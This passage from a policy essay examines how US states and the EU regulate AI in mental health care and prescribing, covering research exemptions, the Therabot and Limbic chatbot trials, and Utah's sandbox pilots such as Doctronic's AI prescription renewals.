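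Rhode Island cites the rules that Vermont should have cited. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) entirely exempts research that follows the patient-consent or de-identification requirements of 45 C.F.R. Part 46 or of the FDA's consent rules, if a healthcare facility's IRB has approved it. The main restriction is that the IRB must be a healthcare facility's. Many companies and some universities use independent IRBs, whose approval would probably not be enough.

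Maine exempts AI interventions used solely within an approved research project, according to *Maine*, by the law firm Orrick. Nevada appears to have no research exemption. Its law, as Orrick describes it, bars providers from making a system built for mental health care available in the state, and giving a chatbot to trial participants makes it available. An exemption matters less in Tennessee, because researchers there can test a chatbot as long as it doesn't pose as a qualified professional.

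These differences also affect researchers in other states. App trials often recruit online from the whole country, so researchers must either satisfy each state's law or exclude residents of states where that is difficult. Excluding them is easier, so a state with a ban and no clear exemption would have less evidence about its own residents than other states have about theirs.

### The Illinois bill

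In February 2026, Representative Bob Morgan, the first-listed sponsor of Illinois's ban, filed a bill that would have exempted "qualified research programs" from it. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), describes academic research under strict oversight as "categorically distinct" from commercial AI therapy. It also would have required academic medical centers to register the programs they already had, which suggests that Morgan expected some to exist.

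The conditions were much stricter than in the other states. An academic medical center would have had to run or supervise the research, and it would have needed a hospital license, accreditation and an affiliation with a medical school or university. Its IRB would have needed expertise in mental health research, AI and research ethics, or access to consultants who had it, and would have had to review the study at least once a year. The researchers would have had to test the system for safety before any participant used it. The simulated patients and expert grading that developers already use would fit this requirement well.

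During the study, the system would have had to be monitored in real time for crises, harmful content and therapeutic errors.

Licensed professionals trained in the system would have had to be available to step in and would have kept ultimate responsibility for each participant's care. Participants would have received a consent form describing the AI and stating that the treatment was experimental, and the study could not have required them to give up standard care to join.

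The bill would also have required a center to register each program within 30 days of IRB approval, and the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation to keep a public registry. A public registry makes it harder to hide an embarrassing study, because outsiders can see that it took place and ask for the results. Centers would have reported annually to the department on the number of participants, serious adverse events, changes to the study and any findings. A center that passed off a commercial service as research would have lost the exemption for that program and could not have sought another for at least two years.

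Even with all this in place, the bill would not have allowed researchers to test the main thing Illinois bans, which is therapy that no licensed professional conducts. It permitted AI "only as adjuncts to, and not replacements for" professionals' services. Researchers could have compared therapy plus a chatbot with therapy alone, which would have shown what a chatbot adds for people who already have a therapist. But the result could be misleading if applied to people without one. A good result might depend on therapists correcting the chatbot's mistakes, and a poor one might mean only that the therapists were already providing what the chatbot could offer.

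According to the bill's findings, research could expand access to treatment for "underserved populations", who often have no therapist. A researcher might try to approximate their situation by having a professional check in briefly each week and calling the chatbot an adjunct to the check-ins. It is doubtful that this would satisfy the bill, and a center that guessed wrong would risk the two-year exclusion.

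ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supported the exemption. But it objected in a comment letter (ATA Action, 2026) that patients could use software in development and then lose access once the FDA cleared it. It also pointed out that the Illinois Act does not count physicians as licensed professionals. HB5003 did not change that definition, so a psychiatrist running a trial might have needed a psychologist or social worker to take clinical responsibility for it.

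The letter is dated March 26, the day before the House Health Care Licenses Committee was due to hold a hearing. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026), the committee canceled the hearing, and the bill went back to the Rules Committee on March 27 under Rule 19(a), which applies to bills that miss a committee deadline. That is the last action listed. Unless legislators revive the bill, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

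### What the Therabot trial found

The Illinois bill would have excluded chatbots that people use without a therapist, and the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested one of these. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on the chatbot, Therabot, at Dartmouth College in 2019. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to produce clinical results in a published trial.

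*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults from across the United States who had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received prompts to use the app for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. The waitlist group got access after the eight weeks.

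Both groups improved, but the Therabot group improved more on every measure. The table shows the average drop in symptom scores since the start of the trial. Each condition has its own scale, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Condition | Therabot, week 4 | Waitlist, week 4 | Therabot, week 8 | Waitlist, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Generalized anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
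| Eating disorder risk | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

The depression figures show the value of a comparison group. Without one, Therabot would have seemed responsible for an improvement of 7.93 points by week 8. But people on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points without the chatbot, so it accounts for only the remaining 3.71. Some of the waitlist group's improvement was probably because people tend to join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better two months later anyway.

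Heinz and colleagues reported standardized effects of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder risk. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The figures come from a statistical model of the odds of improvement. A simpler method, dividing the differences in the table by how much the changes varied between people, gives effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. These are closer to medium than large, though still a worthwhile benefit for an app.

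Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. This bond may help explain the benefit, since people are more likely to follow advice from a therapist they trust, but it would also make a bad reply more dangerous.

Staff read the conversations and contacted participants when necessary. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had said, such as medical advice. The interventions were a sensible precaution, but they mean the trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff. A company with a million users would not have staff read every message, and the trial can't show how those 28 episodes would have ended without that supervision.

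Heinz has since described a use closer to the one in the Illinois bill. In his example, reported by VTDigger, a patient leaves a therapy session with an assignment, such as facing something they fear, and has the chatbot with them while they do it. A trial of that use would address a different question from the 2025 trial, and a state would need results from both to decide what to allow.

### Comparisons with something better than waiting

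A therapy chatbot can easily outperform a waiting list. People on the list know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app expect it to help, and both groups report their own symptoms. The app also gives its users several hours of attention and a daily reminder to think about their mental health. A trial with a waiting list can't separate these effects from any effect specific to the chatbot's therapy.

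Waiting may even slow people's recovery. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) combined the results of many trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who simply received no treatment. Someone who has been promised help in eight weeks may put off looking for it elsewhere. If so, comparing a therapy with a waiting list makes the therapy look more effective than it is.

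McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial with a tougher comparison, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either an app with a generative AI chatbot or a digital workbook with similar exercises. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the app. Over six weeks, people with the app used it 2.4 times as often as the others used the workbook, and for 3.8 times as long in total. Symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups.

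The two trials are compatible. Therabot did better than a waiting list, and the Limbic app did about as well as a workbook. The trials tested different systems, so Therabot might have beaten the workbook too. But the second result shows why beating a waiting list doesn't prove that the AI was responsible. It also shows that people can spend much longer with a chatbot than with a workbook without improving more, which matters to a legislature worried about dependence.

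Researchers often choose a waiting list as the comparison because it keeps a trial small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the standardized effect. Detecting an effect of 0.8 over a waiting list therefore requires about 25 people per group, while detecting a chatbot's advantage of 0.2 over a good workbook requires about 400. These sample sizes are for detecting an average benefit, and detecting rare harms requires far larger ones.

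A comparison with human therapists would be even more demanding. A chatbot that was nearly as good as a therapist and much easier to get could be valuable, so researchers would run a *non-inferiority trial*. They would decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot's results could be, then test whether the results fell within that margin. A state would have good reason to help choose the margin, since it determines how much quality people would give up for easier access.

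### When it is fair to assign people by chance

Assigning sick people to a treatment by chance seems unfair if the researchers already know which treatment is better. The usual answer is *clinical equipoise*, the standard Benjamin Freedman proposed in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). It allows a trial as long as the expert community honestly disagrees about which treatment is better, even if an individual researcher has a hunch. AI therapy easily meets this standard when the alternative is a waiting list or a self-help workbook, because experts disagree about whether chatbots help, and the state bans result partly from that disagreement.

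Giving the comparison group no treatment is harder to justify. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. Talking therapies and medication both work for many people with depression, so a researcher can't assume that eight weeks of waiting is harmless. The best defense of a waiting list is that many participants would have gone without care anyway and the trial leaves them free to seek it. This defense is weaker for someone who joins the trial instead of making an appointment.

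A ban changes the ethics of a trial in two ways. The comparison group misses out on nothing it could have bought legally, so it has less reason to complain than patients who miss out on a treatment already on sale. But the trial may be the only legal way to get the chatbot, so a desperate person may enroll with little thought for the risks. Researchers can reduce this pressure by telling everyone clearly about other sources of help, as HB5003 would have required.

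Ending the trial is also difficult, because people who have come to rely on a chatbot for two months may lose it on the last day, and a ban prevents the company from continuing the service. HB5003 would have covered only services within an approved study. A study plan could reduce the chatbot's use gradually, extend access for people who are doing well, or arrange for a therapist to take over. Researchers need to choose an approach before enrollment begins, because it affects what participants are agreeing to.

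### Who the trials leave out

Heinz and colleagues excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. An IRB would usually require similar exclusions for a first trial, since these are the people a bad reply could hurt most. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, chatbots also deteriorated fastest with manic and psychotic patients.

The exclusions protect participants but make the product look safer than it would be in general use. A trial that excludes most of the people at risk of serious harm may report that none occurred. Once a product is on sale, nobody screens its users this way, and some will hide their symptoms or not recognize them. The Therabot trial also enrolled only adults, so it provides no evidence about teenagers, although protecting children was one reason for the Illinois ban.

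One solution is to widen the trials in steps. The first trial could enroll adults with mild or moderate symptoms. If it went well, the next could include people with occasional suicidal thoughts and keep staff on call at all hours. Later trials could include teenagers with their parents' permission. The IRB would have to approve each step, and the state could require each trial's results to be published before the next one began. This approach is slow, but without it the evidence would mainly cover the people who need the ban least.

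### The cost of limiting trials to academic centers

Academic medical centers are preferable because they have experienced IRBs and hospitals that can admit a participant in a crisis. Their income also does not usually depend on one app. Restricting the exemption to them makes it harder for a company to enroll thousands of paying customers and pass this off as a study.

The restriction slows testing because few institutions qualify and each has its own priorities. A company with a promising system would have to persuade a center to take it on, negotiate a contract and wait for staff to become available. Community clinics and universities without a hospital could take part only under a center's supervision. Participants would tend to live near large teaching hospitals, or at least be comfortable dealing with them, so the results might not apply to a rural patient whose nearest therapist is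 two hours away.

Delay is particularly damaging for AI because a trial's results, even if reliable, may apply to a version that nobody uses anymore. The Therabot trial appeared about six years after work on the system began, although that includes the time spent building it. Companies may replace a model several times in such a period, and Vowels and colleagues found that even a change in instructions can alter how well a chatbot handles risk.

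Running a trial at a university doesn't guarantee independence either. Therabot's developers ran its trial, just as Limbic's employees helped run theirs. A state could address this directly by letting any organization sponsor a trial if it registers the plan in advance, uses an IRB with the right expertise, gives an outside board the power to stop the study, and publishes the results whatever they are. Colorado already lets companies sponsor research under an IRB, but its act doesn't require them to register the plan in advance or publish the results.

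HB5003 would also have required the state to report on the research by July 1, 2029, and the exemption would have ended on January 1, 2030 unless the legislature renewed it. If the bill had passed in the summer of 2026, a center would have had about three years to get approval, recruit participants, follow them and analyze the results in time for the report. An eight-week trial like Therabot's could fit into that period, but a trial that followed people for a year or more would be hard to finish in that time. The bill made no provision for studies still under way when the exemption ended.

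## Allow supervised use in a regulatory sandbox

A research exemption gives a company little reason to pay for a study if it still can't sell the product afterward. In a regulatory sandbox, the company can sell the product because the regulator temporarily waives a rule in return for supervision and data. The regulator can end the waiver if the product causes trouble. If the product does well, lawmakers have evidence from their own state when they next consider the rule.

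Sandbox customers also resemble future customers more closely than trial participants do, because they find the service themselves and have incomplete medical records and other health problems. The drawback is that the regulator lets the public use a product before anyone has shown it is safe, and usually relies on the company for most of the evidence.

Utah has the best-documented AI sandbox in the United States. Hooper Lundy lists other sandbox frameworks in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. It also describes a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

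### How Utah waives a rule

In 2024 the Utah Legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign *regulatory mitigation agreements* with companies. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating. To waive a rule, the office also needs the signature of the agency that enforces it, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks.

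A company can apply if it uses AI, has or wants customers in Utah, and would benefit from relief. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out the steps for health care products. The company submits a proposal of two to ten pages, then a full proposal, usually of 20 to 50 pages. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience assess the full proposal. The office then tries out the product, looks for ways to make it fail, and negotiates the terms. It can agree to drop enforcement, cap penalties or give the company time to correct a violation.

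Once the product is in use, the company reports every month on the product's performance and any adverse events. The office also expects a public report each quarter that compares how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. Near the end of the year, the company reports on safety and benefits and can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can now grant two one-year extensions. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. When the waiver ends, the old rule applies again unless the legislature or the agency has changed it. The office reports to the legislature each year and can recommend new laws. Utah therefore has a regular process through which evidence can lead to a rule change, which the Illinois Act lacks, though no particular result guarantees a change.

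Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes an early mental health agreement, signed in December 2024 between the office and the developer of a wellness app for teenage students. If the app had conversations that legally require a therapist's license, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem. The company also needed a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. This arrangement suits a company that is trying to avoid providing therapy, but it would not allow a test of AI therapy itself, because the company must correct any therapy that occurs.

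### What the Doctronic agreement allows

Utah's best-known pilot lets an AI system renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The state's partner is Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the state published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). On January 6, 2026, more than two months into the 12-month term, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

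A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

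The system must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

The approved list has about 190 drugs, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office added that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners.

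To make this legal, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

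### How doctors' review is withdrawn

The original plan had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician would review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician would review every decision afterward. From then on, physicians would review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The office has since made the first step stricter. Each group of medications now advances separately, after patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The groups are counted separately because 250 successful renewals of allergy pills are weak evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes. If the groups match those classes, the AI would need at least 2,250 prescriptions under full review before every group could advance.

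The change from the first phase to the second matters most for safety. A physician can stop a bad renewal in the first phase, whereas in the second the patient may already have taken the drug by the time anyone notices a mistake. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample only 10% of them.

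The agreement also lists measures of success but sets no required score for them. One measure is the *concordance rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewing physician agrees with the AI. The office therefore has to decide how much agreement is enough after it has seen the results.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from the first phase. The table shows them as Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported them.

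| AI's decision | Share of cases | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first reviewer agreed in 91% of these cases; either the first or second reviewer agreed in 97% |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | Appropriate in 69% of these cases; overly cautious in 31% |

The figures of 91% and 97% describe the same renewals. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. The second physician sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time, which raised the total to 97%.

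The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. Second physicians reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could only raise measured agreement. If they had also checked the renewals the first physician approved, they would probably have objected to some.

Across both rows, the first reviewer agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases, thought it too cautious in about 9%, and wanted more information before renewing in about 6%. The office wrote in the data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Too much caution is less dangerous than too little, but a patient who has to wait for a doctor may run out of medicine.

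The percentages are hard to interpret because neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 cases, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would have had neither physician's approval. A few different judgments could then change the results noticeably, and the sample would be far too small to rule out rare harms.

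### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which needed good results to advance. Even a conscientious reviewer may find it easier to approve a recommendation than to explain an objection. The clinicians in the Kenyan study had no such stake in the product, and they still often adopted harmful AI advice.

The physicians also judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient misunderstood the question, the physician might see nothing wrong. In a stronger test, a second clinician would interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

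Utah reported in slides for the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If that is right, the AI may be about as reliable as a typical reviewer. But second reviews prompted by an objection can't show how often physicians ordinarily disagree. To measure that, the state would need two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases independently.

Agreement also doesn't measure health, since a doctor and an AI might both renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. In an update about three months after the launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, though it had received anecdotal reports of benefits such as help in several languages and at any hour. It had put off measuring most outcomes until later phases, once safety was better established.

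The same update reported no serious safety incidents, which is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to the hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not connect the bleeding to the renewal. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company does not alert that doctor to a renewal, although it does send the renewal information to Surescripts.

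There was also no comparison group. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that Doctronic's users may differ from other patients, which it calls "an unknown self-selection bias". For example, these users may be more comfortable with technology or have no regular doctor.

### The doctors' objections

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor looks for side effects, new interactions and changes in the patient's condition. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

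The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reminded members that the board's role is advisory, and said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase but a weaker one for the later phases, in which the AI would act before or without a physician's review.

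*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported more specific concerns. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. The American Medical Association similarly warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes."

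Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. Doctronic had offered a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. But that study tested diagnosis, and an AI that correctly diagnoses a new illness can still overlook a reason to stop an old drug. Doctronic could have addressed Bressman's objection with a silent trial on real renewal requests.

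Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, told Perrone that economic interests and worries about jobs drive much of the resistance to AI prescribing. Doctors do have a financial interest, but that doesn't refute the point about ulcers. Doctronic, which supplies the data, has a financial interest too.

### The dispute over medical records

The board's concerns led to a more detailed argument about what information the AI needs. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show a falling kidney function score or a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. In its May 6 memorandum, the office considered three policies. The first would require Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record or hold a free telehealth visit before renewing any prescription. The second would require it only to recommend these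 steps and record why a patient refused. The third would leave the rules unchanged.

The office chose the middle option. It argued that other parts of the health system also renew prescriptions without full records. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give emergency refills of some drugs without a doctor's approval. The office also worried about access to care, because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

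Neither argument is decisive. The office conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face, and that long-term records matter most for chronic conditions, which Doctronic treats. People without a primary care provider could also have met the strictest requirement by accepting the free telehealth visit, so the rule would have excluded only those who couldn't provide a record and declined a visit.

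The office also expected the value of the pilot's data to outweigh the remaining risk, a reason that applies to sandboxes generally. This is a reasonable way to justify an experiment, but only if the experiment can answer its question. If the pilot can't separate the AI's effect from differences between patients, it will yield less knowledge for the extra risk than the office assumed.

The office did tighten other rules. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and later removed butalbital, a headache drug. It also proposed that the AI ask patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding and pass any positive answer to a physician. These patients would need to see a physician after about 90 days.

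The memorandum also addressed liability for harm. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. Liability matters for evidence as well as fairness, because a lawsuit can reveal harm that a company's monthly reports miss.

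### The FDA's position

A state can waive only its own rules. The Doctronic agreement leaves federal law in place and makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. An investigational device exemption has the opposite limitation, since it waives some federal rules but not state ones.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care or decisions, and Perrone reported that some experts think this includes Doctronic. The executives would not tell him whether they had asked for the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson told him the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration.

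For now, this leaves Utah officials as the main check on the pilot. Other states may set different standards, and a company could start where the requirements are lightest. A poor result in one state would not automatically stop a pilot in another.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, criticized the state for having no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since responded to both criticisms by publishing the five-month results, beginning an independent review of the Doctronic data and setting up a working group with the medical board. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, office-approved evaluators will also vet new proposals, and outside firms and academic health organizations will check decision logs and test safeguards.

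The state announced the outside evaluators and several new pilots in October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will treat acne, and Expect Fitness will provide physical therapy after childbirth. All three could eventually operate without human review of each decision, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two of the state's major health systems, have also joined the program (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

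The Nolla pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can diagnose a condition and start a treatment. But it has stricter limits in other ways, covering only adults with milder acne and a few creams and gels, and excluding anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. An earlier pilot with Legion Health, described by the Utah Department of Commerce, covers renewals of antidepressants and some other psychiatric drugs. Its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects.

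The newer agreements also set scores for ending full review, as the table shows.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review at the start | Score needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | One physician reviews each renewal | None stated in the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | One physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
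| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat milder acne | Two physicians review each prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops |

Setting the required score in advance makes a poor result harder to excuse, but the score can be set too high. The state's comparison implies that physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals agreed with one another only about 91% of the time. If so, the 98% required of Legion may be higher than two careful doctors would reach on similar cases. Legion's narrower range of drugs may make agreement easier. If it doesn't, the company could pass only if its reviewers deferred to the AI.

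Changing the software also creates a difficulty, because the new version might make different mistakes and the earlier agreement rates would not fully apply to it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers found it too cautious. The agreement does not require full physician review to restart after such a change. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in JAMA Health Forum that once people accept an AI system, its developer may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

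### What a sandbox would need to show cause and effect

A sandbox could avoid the self-selection problem if the regulator assigned some customers at random. In the Doctronic pilot, the state could randomly send patients who ask for a renewal to either the AI or a telehealth doctor. It could then compare how many days patients in each group went without medicine, how often they needed emergency care, and how often they continued a drug they should have stopped.

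Random assignment could also test whether it is safe to withdraw doctors' review. Once a medication group is ready for the second phase, physicians could continue to check a random half of its renewals before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy and check the rest afterward. The state now moves a whole group at once. If problems then increase, it can't easily tell whether the reduced review caused the increase or the patients or software changed.

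Such a trial would need more people than the 1,250 patients covered by the first two phases of the original plan combined. Suppose 20% of patients who use a telehealth doctor run out of medicine, and the state wants to know whether the AI reduces this to 15%. The trial would need about 900 people in each group, or 1,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The state would also need to commit to the main outcome measures before seeing any results. The office and Doctronic have instead adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement" during the pilot. That flexibility helps officials respond to surprises, but it also lets the parties drop a measure that might show bad results. Publishing an analysis plan at the start, and explaining any later change, would reduce this risk.

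Independent evaluators would need the original records, not just the company's summaries. They could choose their own sample of cases and hide the AI's recommendations from the physicians reviewing those cases. They could also look for harm in hospital records and insurance claims, with patients' permission where the law requires it, rather than wait for patients to complain. The red-team test of Doctronic, in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave, found possible weaknesses, but the office's public update described them only in general terms.

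A useful public record should also include failures, such as pilots that ended early, harmful errors that a physician caught, and safety scores a company failed to reach. This need not expose trade secrets, an objection companies might raise, because a regulator can report an error rate without revealing how the software works.

There appears to be no published example of an AI sandbox that randomly assigned users. Utah's agreements vary the amount of review over time but don't create a comparison group. One likely reason for the lack of random assignment is that companies join a sandbox to reach customers, and random assignment would send some of them elsewhere. It would also make the pilot look more like research, which could require an IRB's approval. The regulator has some bargaining power because it can make random assignment a condition of the waiver.

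### Whether this would work for AI therapy

A state that bans AI therapy could create a similar sandbox by law, but Utah's phases would be difficult to copy because a therapy client expects a reply within seconds, while a prescription renewal can wait for a doctor's approval. If a clinician had to approve every message, the study would test a slower service than the one the company wanted to sell. If clinicians instead read the conversations afterward, they might discover a dangerous reply too late.

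The nearest equivalent would be to have a clinician watch conversations live and interrupt when necessary. The first clients could be adults with mild symptoms who already had a therapist. The regulator could then reduce supervision for a random group and compare symptoms and crises between the groups. Live supervision would cost far more per client than checking renewals, since a conversation can last an hour. Clinicians might also disagree about when to interrupt.

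## Do not test some uses on people at all

Proponents of trials and sandboxes assume that good results would count in favor of allowing a use. Opponents of some AI uses reject this assumption because they believe those uses wrong people even when the system works, and that a trial would wrong its participants in the same way. An employer that reads its workers' feelings through a camera intrudes on them whether or not the readings are right. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection and might even strengthen it, because a correct reading reveals more about a worker's feelings than a wrong one.

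### Who wants bans on principle

The European Union has written this view into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and prohibits a short list of practices. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), these practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values". Those values are human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, and reducing a system's error rate would do little to protect most of them.

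ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, called in its 2021 report *Emotional Entanglement* for a ban on developing, selling or using emotion recognition, because it considered the technology inconsistent with human rights standards. A ban on development would also stop laboratory tests. The digital-rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights campaigned for the AI Act to prohibit emotion recognition in every setting.

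In a 2021 joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a position in between. They recommended prohibiting AI that infers people's emotions, with exceptions for health and research, so the ban would still allow some studies of it.

### Whether consent answers the objection

Trials use volunteers, and people can consent to things that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery. For some uses, this is a good reply to the objection that testing wrongs people. It is hard to see how a study wrongs an adult who chooses to confide in a therapy chatbot and knows it is a machine. The claim that patients are owed a human therapist is a stronger objection to a clinic that replaces its staff than to a trial whose participants asked for the chatbot.

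Consent is doubtful when a worker's boss asks her to test emotion recognition, because refusing could harm her career. Researchers could avoid this pressure by paying volunteers to play employees in a mock office. But the volunteers would have no job to lose, so the study couldn't show whether real workers hide their feelings or stop complaining.

For other uses, consent would change what researchers are testing. A "nudification" app makes a realistic naked picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. If a volunteer agrees, the researchers are no longer studying the use that people object to.

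Hiding the system's output doesn't always make a test acceptable either. The silent trial of EAGLE in New York did not change the cancer patients' care, but a silent trial of emotion recognition at work would still record and analyze employees' faces, which is a large part of what opponents object to.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act now prohibits ten practices, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The original eight are seriously harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, inferring emotions at work and in education, using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation, and live biometric identification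 by police in public places. In July 2026 legislators added AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on December 2.

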